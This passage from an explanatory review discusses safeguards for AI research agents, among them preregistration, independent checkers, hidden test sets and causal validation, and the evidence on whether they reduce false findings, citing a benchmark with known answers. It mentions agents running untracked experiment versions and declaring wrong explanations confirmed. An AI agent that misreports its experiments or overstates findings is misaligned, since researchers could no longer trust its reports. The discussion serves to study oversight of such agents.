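The template's rules for handling refusals matter less in interpretability, because measuring activations doesn't require the model to answer a question. An interpretability version would also need an entry, missing from the template, for what the research agent may have already learned from published papers.

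Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost is the reason to preregister, because cost no longer limits how many versions a researcher tries. Others can easily repeat a cheap experiment, as Horton's argument implies, but repeating the published version doesn't reveal the versions that failed. Vaccaro accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie about the pilot history. An honest researcher who uses agents can also misreport that history because they don't know what the agents tried.

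### Whether the safeguards reduce false findings

No published experiment seems to compare how many false findings research agents produce with and without an independent checker, hidden data or preregistration. The studies of checkers and logs measure how many faults someone can detect afterwards. Vaccaro shows how far results can vary, but not that researchers who use the template make fewer false claims.

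HyVE provides the closest evidence because the correct answers are known. Removing its validation step lowered the score for role descriptions by 0.07 with Claude and 0.06 with Gemini, but by only 0.01 with GPT-5.4 and Qwen. Causal tests therefore seem to help some agents a little, even when those agents design and judge the tests themselves.

Researchers could also use networks with known circuits to test the other safeguards directly. They could randomly assign agents to work with or without a critic or a hidden test set, then count the wrong explanations that each group declares confirmed. Tan notes that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the evaluating agent, and the same networks could help with that problem.
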